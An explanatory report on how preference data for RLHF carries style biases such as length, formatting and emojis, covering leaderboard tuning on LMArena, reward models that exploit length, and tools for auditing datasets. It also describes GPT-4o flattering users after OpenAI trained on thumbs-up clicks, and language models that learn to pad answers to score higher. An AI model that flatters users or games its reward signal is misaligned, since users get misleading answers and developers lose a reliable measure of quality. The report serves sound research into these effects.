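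Picking the best of many scores favours lucky models as well as good ones. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' margins of error overlap. It estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points (equivalent to winning about 51.6% of the time), and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

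New votes remove the luck from a variant's score, but they come from the same kind of visitor, so any advantage from style remains. Suppose the real appeal of 27 variants to Arena's visitors varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds random variation of the same size to their scores. The best score will be about 28 points above the average. About half of that lead is luck and will disappear with new votes, leaving about 14 points. LMArena regards any lasting gain as a substantial improvement in the model, but if the winning variant differed only in using more emojis, it would have gained only because visitors like them.

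Developers can also train on the data they collect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena points out that an AI judge, not human voters, decides the winners on ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much such training would raise a model's score on Arena itself.

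The rules LMArena (2025) published in September still let developers test several private variants and receive their conversation data. LMArena marks a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Willison objects that keeping the other variants' scores private encourages companies to tune models for the leaderboard.

This tuning also makes Arena's votes less informative as preference data. Once every company's models use many emojis, few pairs of responses will differ in emoji use, and new votes will reveal little about the preference for emojis that may have caused the change.

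## What models learn from a dataset's style

Training can turn a slight preference in the data into a strong tendency in the model. A reward model may give more weight to length or formatting than the labellers did, and a language model trained to score highly on it will then produce longer or more heavily formatted responses. Researchers can test this effect more directly than they can test labellers' motives, because they can change the data, train again and compare the results.

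### From a slight preference to longer answers

In an early study from 2023, Singhal and colleagues used Llama-7B, a small and now old model, to train reward models on WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD data. They then used RLHF to train language models against those reward models. WebGPT's contractors had chosen the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. But when the WebGPT reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72.

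| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean answer length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Of the three datasets, WebGPT had the lowest chosen-longer rate but the highest correlation, so the rate is a poor guide to how heavily a reward model will rely on length. The WebGPT reward model may have learned little besides length, since it predicted 61.5% of choices, only about six points more than a rule that always picks the longer answer. The Stack Exchange model predicted 70% and relied less on length. RLCD does not fit this explanation, because its reward model was the most accurate, at 80%, but still followed length closely.

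To calculate the last row of the table, the researchers sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared the average score in each band before and after RLHF. An improvement within a band cannot come from length. For WebGPT, nearly all of the improvement came from moving into longer bands. The share that came from within bands, 2%, is imprecise because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. It rose to 15% with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the maximum length before training, which left less room for a gain from length.

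### Length as the only reward

If length explains most of the gain in score, a developer might get similar results without any labels. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

A formula scored answers to WebGPT prompts by length alone, with a target of 156 tokens. An answer of exactly that length scored 1, one of 100 tokens scored 0.64, and one of 230 tokens scored 0.53.

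The researchers compared each trained model with its starting model on 500 prompts, using language models as judges. The table shows how often each trained model won and its mean answer length in tokens. For the last row, the starting model wrote eight answers and the researchers kept the longest.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
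| RLHF with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The formula did about as well as the reward models. With 500 prompts, differences of one or two points could easily be chance. The labels therefore added little that these judges could detect. The judges may themselves favour long answers, and no humans compared the models.

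Length alone does not explain the results. On WebGPT prompts, the model trained with the formula wrote shorter answers than the longest-of-eight method did but won more often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drift kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description instead. Without the penalty, its win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The researchers also chose targets that kept the answers from becoming too long, whereas an ordinary reward model has to learn from the data how long is too long.

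### How a few pairs can shift a model

A model can learn to prefer a style even when only a small part of the dataset favors it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, less than 1% of the data was enough to introduce such a preference.

The Bradley–Terry formula suggests how this can happen, because only pairs whose answers differ in format affect the value that a reward model places on lists. Take a dataset of 10,000 pairs in which only 100 set a list against prose, and the list wins 90 of them. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the best-fitting value for a list is ln(90/10), or about 2.2 points, which gives a list a 90% chance of beating prose. The other 9,900 pairs do nothing to reduce it. If 5,000 of them also set lists against prose, and each format won half, the value would fall to about 0.03. A small biased sample therefore matters most when the rest of the data contain few comparisons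 of the same kind. (A real reward model can also generalise from related features, so this calculation is only a rough guide.)

To study length bias, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently their reward models ranked each training pair. Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, meaning that the models learned little from them. When the models were confident and right, the longer answer was usually the preferred one. When they were confident and wrong, they had nearly always chosen the longer answer over a preferred shorter one. A minority of easy pairs seems to have taught the models to rely on length, which misled them on other pairs.

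### Correcting for length

Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often had very different effects on the three datasets. For Stack Exchange, the correlation between score and length almost disappeared, and the language model trained on the balanced data wrote answers of 148 tokens, compared with 257 after ordinary RLHF. The judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. For WebGPT, the correlation disappeared too, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. For RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62, so balancing the data does not guarantee that a reward model will ignore length.

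Developers can also adjust the training instead of the data. When Singhal and colleagues rescaled the WebGPT rewards during RLHF, answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230 and still won 49% of comparisons with the longer ones, so most of the extra length evidently hadn't helped. Other adjustments were less successful; a length penalty, for example, stopped the model from learning at all on two of the three datasets.

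A more recent method estimates the bias before removing it. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and train a small second network to predict its scores from length alone. They then train the reward model further with two aims, to predict people's choices and to keep its scores uncorrelated with the second network's predictions:

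loss = |ρ(r, f(length))| − average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward model's score, f is the second network and ρ is the correlation between their outputs. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps so that f can adjust as the reward model changes.

In data from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, scores rose almost linearly with answer length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or dipped slightly. A fixed penalty per token cannot match this curve because it would be either too weak for short answers or too harsh for long ones.

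| Reward model (Qwen2.5-7B) | Accuracy when the longer answer won | Accuracy when the shorter answer won | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| Fitted correction | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that number would have missed the improvement on pairs where the shorter answer won. With another model, Gemma2-9B, the ordinary reward model was right on only 47.6% of those pairs, which is worse than guessing. The fitted correction raised this to 66.4%.

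The correction also helped when the reward models were used to train language models. Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to relabel 8,000 preference pairs, then trained a language model on the new labels with DPO. With the fitted correction, answers averaged 174 tokens, compared with 254 without it, and GPT-4 preferred them to the starting model's answers 67.3% of the time, compared with 61.7%. Because GPT-4 tends to favour longer texts, the higher win rate for shorter answers is fairly good evidence that the correction did not reduce quality.

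The method assumes that the ideal correlation between length and reward is zero. Zhao and colleagues concede that this may be wrong, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for it. Accuracy fell by seven points on pairs where the labeller had preferred the longer answer, in some cases perhaps because it was more informative. Zhao and colleagues also describe ALBM, another 2025 method, which adjusts the reward according to the prompt and could in principle avoid penalising length when the prompt asks for a detailed report. Anthropic's early replies are much shorter than today's chatbot answers, so the curve may have a different shape for newer data.

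The same approach could correct for formatting if f took the number of lists or bold passages as input instead of the length. Zhao and colleagues tested only length, and a reward model corrected for one feature may still rely on another that often accompanies it.

### Transfer between datasets

A reward model that has learned one dataset's style should do worse on another dataset. Le and colleagues trained a separate Llama-3.1-8B reward model on each of three helpfulness datasets, using the datasets' own labels, and tested each model on all three.

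| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 18 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on its own test set. About seven of those points reflect a harder test, since even the model trained on Anthropic Helpful reached only 72.6% there. The other roughly 12 points come from training on different data. Always guessing the longer answer would score about 59% on Anthropic Helpful, only two points less than the HelpSteer3 model. In a repeat of the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the HelpSteer3 model scored 58.4%, slightly below that baseline.

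Differences in style could make a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 less accurate on Anthropic's dataset. HelpSteer3 contains long answers from recent models, while Anthropic's early models seldom used lists or headings, so what the reward model learned about layout would be of little use on their replies. Length is a less likely cause, because the longer answer won slightly more often than not in both datasets.

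But the prompts and labelling rules also differ, so these experiments cannot separate their effects from the effect of style. The Anthropic training set is also more than six times as large as HelpSteer3's, so the model trained on it may have had an advantage unrelated to style.

Some of the loss may come from the training method. In related experiments, the researchers trained reward models on labels from a smaller model and added a penalty for changing how the larger model represents text internally. When Llama was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the penalty raised accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2% with the same data. With Qwen, it lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 56.8%, so it does not reliably help.

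Having HelpSteer3's labellers judge Anthropic's pairs of replies would narrow down the causes. If the HelpSteer3 reward model predicted their choices 72% of the time, the labelling standard would explain most of the 12-point drop in accuracy. If accuracy stayed at 61%, the prompts, the answers or the size of the training set would be more likely causes.

### A shortcut in pairs from two models

In some datasets, style predicts the label because it reveals which model wrote the answer. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposed a cheap way to build preference pairs without a judge, in which a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this method can go wrong.

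Let p be the share of the larger model's answers that contain some mark, such as a bulleted list, and q the share of the smaller model's answers that contain it. Someone who guesses that the answer with the mark is the chosen one, and tosses a coin when both or neither have it, is right with probability

p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q)

If a larger model writes the chosen responses and uses bullets in 80% of them, while a smaller model writes the rejected ones and uses bullets in 30%, bullets alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. Adding prompts will not help, because the two models will still use bullets at different rates. An overall count can also hide the problem. If the percentages were reversed for coding prompts, and these made up half the data, bullets would not predict the chosen response overall, but a language model that took the subject into account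 could still use them to identify it 75% of the time.

Curci and colleagues found stylistic differences between chosen and rejected responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They counted 11 features other than length, including bold text, numbered lists, a box around the final answer and a row of hash signs before it. They then used a simple classifier to distinguish chosen from rejected responses by these features alone. Its AUC was 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00, a perfect separation, for another. Length was a strong cue in other data, where Gemma2-27B's answers were longer than Gemma2-9B's 87% of the time. In the two OLMo 2 pairs, the larger model's answer was longer slightly less than half the time, so a check on length alone would have found little wrong with them.

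To test whether this harms training, the researchers took an existing dataset in which many models had written the answers and an AI judge had ranked them. They kept its prompts and replaced the answers with those from a single pair of models, and did this for five pairs. They also tried a version with nine models and no judge, in which models with better benchmark scores wrote the chosen responses. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, on seven benchmarks after DPO.

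| Model trained | Many models, AI judge | One pair of models (average of five) | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

During training, models given answers from a single pair of models ranked chosen above rejected responses about 27 percentage points more accurately than those given the original data, yet they hardly improved on the benchmarks. Curci and colleagues conclude that the models were probably learning to recognise who wrote an answer instead of how good it was.

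This fits the results but is not proven. The researchers did not remove the marks and retrain, because the relevant marks vary too much between subjects. Some of the gap between the first two columns may also come from worse labels, since the size rule marks the larger model's answer as chosen even when it is wrong, while an AI judge looks at each pair. The nine-model version avoids the judge and helped three of the four models, but it recovered less than half of the lost performance in each case. The benchmarks measure skills such as mathematics and following instructions, not whether the trained models began to use more bullets or boxes.

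No person labelled these pairs, but the formula extends to human data. Suppose people choose the stronger model's answer with probability a, for reasons unrelated to bullets. A guess based on bullets is then right with probability ½ + ½(2a − 1)(p − q). With a at 70% and the same p and q as before, this gives 60%. A developer who trains on votes between one strong and one weak chatbot could therefore accidentally teach a model the stronger chatbot's formatting. Drawing answers from many models reduces the risk, unless better models generally use more bullets.

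### Reversing 1,000 Arena labels

A developer who knows which feature is causing a problem can go back to the pairs that contain it. Movva and colleagues did this for Arena visitors' tendency to vote against refusals, even of harmful requests.

A reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the Arena votes picked the right answer to only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Random guessing would score 25%. A score so far below chance means the model had learned to prefer unsafe answers, rather than merely failed to learn about safety.

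They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and retrained the reward model. After 1,000 swaps, safety accuracy was 46.2%. Scores on the rest of the benchmark, which includes mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation between votes and refusals, because the researchers changed particular labels and the model's behaviour changed with them. It also shows that the feature found the responsible pairs well enough to be useful, though its description was imprecise. The repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, so either other pairs reflected the same preference or the reward model needed safety examples that Arena does not contain.

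The same swaps would change Arena's ranking of chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would gain 112 points, enough to win about 66% of votes against a chatbot that previously had the same score. Of the 30 chatbots, 16 would move by at least 50 points. These models are older, but the size of the changes shows how much a ranking can depend on one feature of the votes.

Swapping labels suits a preference that the developer wants to reverse, but developers would more often want a model to be indifferent to formatting. If the answer with more Markdown won 600 of 1,000 pairs, swapping the labels on 100 of those 600 would leave each side with 500 wins, while swapping all 600 would teach the model to avoid Markdown. Swapped labels also no longer record what anyone chose. A developer who wants every label to match a real choice could instead remove 200 of the 600 pairs, which leaves 400 wins on each side but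 less data.

### Thumbs-up clicks and GPT-4o

OpenAI linked GPT-4o's flattery after the April 2025 update to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Developers rarely publicly link a deployed model's behaviour to feedback from its users.

Clicks can encourage flattery even if they make up only a small part of the reward. If the existing reward scored a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, and a click-based reward scored it one point above, adding the clicks at half weight would put the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead. The model would then learn to flatter even though the existing reward still discouraged it. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account describes the direction of the effect but not its size.

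Arena visitors tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This makes the explanation more plausible, because ChatGPT users also judge answers to their own questions. Unlike Arena visitors, ChatGPT users usually see only one answer, so they can reward a reassuring answer without having read a franker one.

The case is weaker evidence than the Arena relabelling because OpenAI changed several things in the same update. Retraining the model with the other changes but without the clicks would show how much the clicks contributed.

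## How to characterise a preference dataset before training

A developer can learn a good deal about a preference dataset's style before training on it. The five steps in the table are ordered roughly by the resources they require, from least to most, and a developer can stop once the style is clear enough for the planned use.

| Step | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record how the data came about | Staff time | Effects that nobody intended or noticed |
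| 2. Count length and formatting | A short program | Tone, and features that usually occur together |
| 3. Predict choices from style alone | A regression and one reward model | Whether people chose the style or the content that came with it |
| 4. Search for unexpected features | Many calls to a language model | Features that the search method cannot express |
| 5. Have other people relabel a sample | New labels | What the original labellers wanted from their own questions |

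### Recording how the data came about

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed that the makers of a language dataset publish a structured description of it. The third version of the scheme, which McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, has 17 headings. Dataset makers who use it describe the people who wrote the text separately from the people who labelled it, including their ages, first languages and number. For machine-written text, they describe the people behind the model's training data, if known. Chatbot companies rarely publish this information, so the model's name and version will usually be more useful.

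McMillan-Major and Bender advise collectors to draft the description before they gather any data, because people forget the reasons for their choices. They also tell collectors to state what they don't know, which for a preference dataset includes any missing labelling instructions.

In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) focus on the labelling, asking for the exact instructions, how the collector chose and tested the wording, what labellers earned, how they could raise questions, and how individual judgments became final labels. In their hypothetical example, a research team tries several wordings in small pilots and keeps the one that confuses people least. Equally clear wordings could still lead labellers to prefer answers of different lengths, so a pilot for preference data should also compare how often they choose the longer answer under each wording.

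Both schemes cover many kinds of language data. For preference data, a collector should also record:

- each version of the instructions, with its dates
- whether the screen rendered Markdown, streamed the answers and randomised their order
- whether labellers could choose a tie
- which models wrote the answers, with their system prompts and length limits
- an anonymous number for each labeller, and the time spent on each choice.

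### Counting length and formatting

For each pair, a program can record the differences in length and in the number of lists, headers, bold passages and emojis. The developer then calculates, separately for each source and topic, how often the chosen response is longer and how often it has more of each other feature. A pooled figure can hide opposite tendencies, as it does for the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF.

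*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models that learn from harmful preferences, contains a table that could serve as a template. For each dataset, it gives the average number of tokens and of hedging words in chosen and rejected responses, the difference between them, and the share of pairs in which the chosen response has more. The two harmful training sets were well balanced, but in the control set the chosen responses were 29% longer and had 37% more hedges. Exclamation marks appeared in 41% of the control set's chosen responses and in none of its rejected ones. Training on the control set made the reward model more sensitive to hedging, which may have affected the study's results. Researchers can therefore introduce a style difference by accident even when they build pairs for a controlled comparison.

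Some features need a language model to measure them. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) uses simple rules to measure length and variety of vocabulary, but has a model rate from 0 to 10 how much each response agrees with or flatters the user. The rules are easier to reproduce, since a different model might give different ratings.

Sampling error limits how finely a developer can divide the data. If a share p of n randomly sampled pairs has a longer chosen response, the 95% margin of error is

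margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest at p = 0.5. Setting it to two percentage points and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400 pairs

Halving the margin to one point would take four times as many pairs. A program can measure length in every pair of a finished dataset, so this calculation matters most to someone who is still buying labels or planning to judge features by hand. It is also useful for spotting topics with too few pairs to interpret. With 200 pairs, the margin is about seven points, so a rate of 56% could easily be chance.

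The formula assumes independent choices. If each labeller contributes m pairs and choices by the same labeller have a correlation of ρ, the required number of pairs is multiplied by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 pairs per labeller and a correlation of 0.05, the 2,400 pairs become about 4,700.

### Predicting choices from style alone

A regression can combine the counts and show how much of the labelling they predict together. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) gives a suitable recipe, although a language model scores its features. The analyst rescales each feature to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, subtracts one answer's values from the other's, and fits a logistic regression to the choices. This resembles Arena's style control without the terms for each chatbot's strength. The analyst fits the weights on most of the data and measures accuracy on the rest, keeping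 all pairs that share a prompt on the same side of the split. A full reward model, trained and tested on the same pairs, provides the comparison:

share = (style accuracy − 50%) / (reward model accuracy − 50%)

If style alone predicts 60% of choices and the reward model predicts 70%, style's share of the reward model's improvement over guessing is one half, or 10 of 20 percentage points. Singhal and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this calculation with length as the only feature. Always picking the longer answer gained 5.7 of the reward model's 11.5 points above guessing on WebGPT, and 9.6 of 20 points on Stack Exchange. The share is about half in both cases, although the WebGPT reward model relied on length much more. Like the chosen-longer rate, the share describes the data and not what a model will learn from them.

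A reward model's accuracy can also understate how predictable the preferences are. When Oprea and Bâra gave a text-based model the length of each response as an extra input, its accuracy rose from 72% to 75%, so it had evidently not extracted all the useful information about length from the text.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses style-only regressions to check a benchmark for reward models. Neither of its two classifiers exceeded 65% accuracy, and the paper concludes that the benchmark does not reward superficial cues. That conclusion is somewhat generous, because 65% would be well above the 50% expected from guessing. In a more informative test, the paper paraphrased the responses and found that reward models' preferences largely stayed the same. A developer could run the same test on a sample of preference pairs.

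Style can predict choices partly because it reveals which model wrote an answer. In Chen's study of people's ratings, the model's identity and the response's position explained 19.5% of the variation between responses in the same conversation. This rose to 22.6% with text-based measures of the qualities in the survey, to 23.1% with length, formatting and similar features instead, and to 25.6% with both. The two sets of features carried mostly separate information, but each added much less than model identity and position explained on their own. When both responses came from the same model, weights from earlier ratings predicted only 54.8% of people's preferences. Repeating the style-only regression on pairs from a single model is a simple way to check how much of its accuracy depends on identifying the model.

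### Scale, noise and information content

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin propose three measures for comparing preference datasets and test them on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of Arena votes, using reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. None of the measures concerns style directly, and the first two require training several reward models.

Scale is the gain in accuracy from using more of the dataset. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF reached 95% of their final accuracy with 10–25% of the data, depending on the model. Those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF needed at least half. More data sometimes lowered performance on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. If a quarter of a dataset works nearly as well as all of it, a developer can filter out pairs with an unwanted style without losing much accuracy.

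To measure tolerance of label noise, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs. With 30% of labels swapped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. A short calculation shows why. If people prefer A with probability a, swapping a share p of the labels changes this to

½ + (1 − 2p)(a − ½)

An 80% preference for A becomes 62% when p is 0.3, so A is still the better guess. The reward models' predictions also moved towards 50%, usually without crossing it.

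Shen and colleagues suggest that better datasets tolerate more noise. This could be misleading for style, because a dataset in which the chosen response always had more bullet points would tolerate noise very well, since the pattern is easy to learn. The researchers also recommend reporting calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. For UltraFeedback it fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when they added 30% noise, and a model that always predicts 50% would have no calibration error, so a low value does not mean the labels are clean.

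Information content depends on how similar the two answers are. The researchers measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and counted pairs below 0.8 as highly informative. Training on these pairs instead of a random sample of the same size often helped the smallest model, but made little difference to the larger ones. An embedding mostly reflects meaning, so a list and a paragraph with the same content would probably count as uninformative, although such a pair is ideal for revealing a preference about layout.

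The researchers excluded examples longer than 512 tokens, which makes their results less relevant to today's long, heavily formatted answers.

### Searching for unexpected features

The previous steps test only features that someone thought of. Movva and colleagues' sparse autoencoders are one way to find others. Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, is another. It looks for a short list of written principles, called a constitution, that lets a language model reproduce the labels:

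1. A language model reads individual pairs with their labels and proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to many pairs, and says whether it favours the first answer, the second or neither.
5. The program drops principles that apply to less than 10% of pairs, ranks the others by correct minus incorrect votes, and keeps the best.

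The method can recover preferences that the language model would not normally express. When the researchers reversed human labels from AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between AI answers, GPT-4o alone agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. Given principles derived from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of reversed labels it had not seen.

The researchers then used Inverse Constitutional AI to look for biases. A principle favouring numbered lists matched 72% of the PRISM choices it applied to, whereas Movva and colleagues found that PRISM answers without lists or steps did slightly better. One likely reason for the difference is that Inverse Constitutional AI doesn't hold length constant. A developer who finds a principle about formatting should therefore test it in a regression that controls for length before acting on it.

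Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, turned the method into a free toolkit, which can test either a prepared list of traits or newly discovered ones. A language model judges which answer in each pair shows more of a trait, and the toolkit calculates

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait, and it indicates how measurable the preference is. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures the expressed preference as agreement with the labellers beyond chance. The toolkit sets chance agreement at 50%, so κ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. Strength is κ times relevance. If formatting differs in 60% of pairs and the more structured answer wins 64% of those, κ is 0.28 and the strength is 0.28 × 0.6, or about 0.17. A trait that differs in only 20% of pairs has about the same strength if the answer showing more of it wins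 92.5% of those, so a developer should look at both relevance and κ.

In 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, the toolkit measured a strength of 0.17 for structured formatting and 0.16 for verbosity. Movva and colleagues found a 19-point change in win rate for Markdown across 45% of Arena pairs, which corresponds to a strength of about 0.09. Part of the difference is probably because their method, unlike the toolkit, held length constant, but the two analyses also used different votes and definitions.

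The toolkit can also compare models, which lets a developer check whether a trained model has acquired the style favoured in its data. A 2026 revision of the paper tracks the Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini families over about a year, during which ChatGPT's style was the least stable. It also compares the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick. The version on Arena was more verbose in nearly every pair (strength 0.97) and used more bold and italic text (0.96).

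*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) shows that a list of principles explains less than it seems to, because it doesn't specify how to choose when one principle favours brevity and another favours examples. On data from PRISM, AlpacaEval and Arena, a language model that read the whole list and picked the better response in each pair matched 64.5% of human labels. A majority vote with one vote per principle matched 60.7%. The two procedures agreed on only 73% of pairs.

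Individual principles are ambiguous too. Different models agreed on which answer a principle favoured about 72% of the time, while repeated runs of the same model agreed 80.5% of the time. Clifford and colleagues improved the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting others using counterexamples. This raised agreement between the two procedures to 78% and nearly eliminated the gap in accuracy, but different models still interpreted the principles differently. Anyone who publishes such a list should name the model that applied it and the rule for combining the votes.

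A search for style cues that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for simple text features that predict a label. It found length and formatting cues in several parts of RewardBench 2, but in the part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. *UNMASK* notes that the search cannot distinguish between the absence of a style signal in this part and a signal that its features cannot describe.

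### Relabelling a shared sample

The last step is the only one that separates the labellers' tastes from the answers they saw. Suppose the longer answer wins 64% of the time in dataset 1, which volunteers labelled, and 56% in dataset 2, which paid workers labelled. The developer asks the paid workers to judge a random sample from dataset 1, and they choose the longer answer 62% of the time. The eight-point difference then splits into two parts:

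(64 − 62) + (62 − 56) = 2 + 6

Two points of the difference come from the labellers, and six from the prompts and answers. If the volunteers also judged dataset 2, we could check whether the split is the same in the other direction. Both groups must also see the same screen and instructions, or the effects of any differences in these will be mistaken for differences between the people.

Having both groups judge the same pairs saves money. If they disagree on 30% of the pairs, about 1,500 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 56% and 60%. If the groups judge different pairs, each group needs about 2,400.

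MultiPref, a public dataset, already has several kinds of labeller judging the same answers. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled each of its 10,000 pairs. Findeis and colleagues calculated the strength of several style preferences for each:

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
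| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |

All the groups had similar preferences. When one answer in a pair was more verbose, the experts chose it about 65% of the time and the non-experts about 68%. Replacing the non-experts with experts would therefore change this dataset's style only slightly. *Style Over Substance* found the reverse for judgments of helpfulness, so neither result is safe to generalise.

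Relabelling works less well for Arena votes, because the original visitors were judging answers to their own questions. A recruited labeller can see the same text but does not need the answer in the same way. Some of the apparent difference between people would therefore come from whether they had asked the question themselves.

### Choosing a remedy

| Choice | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
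| Keep the data | The labellers' taste matches that of the intended users | Training may exaggerate the preference |
| Filter | The unwanted preference comes from pairs that the developer can identify | Useful information disappears with them |
| Relabel | The developer has a clear standard for the disputed pairs | Swapped labels no longer record anyone's choice |
| Reweight | The data contain many pairs on both sides | Over-correction |
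| Collect again | The paired answers hardly differ on the feature | Cost and delay |
| Personalise | People differ consistently from one another | Too few labels per person |

Movva and colleagues' repair of the Arena votes shows that relabelling can work when a feature identifies the right pairs. Reweighting keeps every label but makes some count for more. If the longer answer wins 60% of pairs, giving those pairs a weight of 0.83 and the others 1.25 makes each group half of the total weight. This correction can be too crude because it treats all long answers alike.

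*Patterning in Practice* (2026) compares a correction based only on length with a method that adjusts the training data using estimates of how the model responds to that data. One of the tests was RM-Bench, where style favours the better answer in easy pairs and the worse answer in hard pairs.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
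| The paper's method | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length-only correction | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only correction reversed the bias, and the model then did better on hard pairs than on easy ones. It also lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for the other method. The result comes from a single run, and a weaker length correction might have done better.

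Collecting new data is the only real solution when a preference is not measurable, as with headings in HH-RLHF.

Before personalising, a developer should check that individual tastes predict new choices. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) measures how much personal adjustments improve a shared reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. It also compares predictions that use a person's own adjustments with those that use someone else's. Movva and colleagues' adjustment for lists gained at most 1.1 points on a similar test.

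Findeis and colleagues wrote separate constitutions for two Arena visitors, based on 9 and 12 votes. Each constitution matched its own visitor's votes better than the other visitor's. But the researchers tested the constitutions on the same votes they had used to write them, so the experiment does not show that a dozen votes are enough to predict someone's next choice.

### Removing or respecting a preference

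Developers who want to remove a style preference argue that it makes labels a less reliable measure of quality. For example, assertive wording hid errors from crowd workers, and Arena visitors rewarded responses that agreed with doubtful claims about morality and relationships. Those who would keep the preference reply that readers are entitled to like headings or a friendly tone, and that removing it replaces the readers' taste with the developer's.

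Chen's results fit either position. Length, which the survey had left out, was the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings. People may value length, or they may be following a habit they would reject if someone pointed it out. A survey that included length, followed by a chance to revise the ratings, would help distinguish the two.

The best evidence for respecting a preference would be that labellers still have it when both answers have the same content and they have time to read them, and that a second group of labellers resembling the intended users shares it. The case for removing a preference is much stronger if it disappears with careful reading or leads people to choose inaccurate answers. A genuine preference can also be specific to a task. For example, someone who likes bullet points in travel advice may not want them in a letter of condolence.

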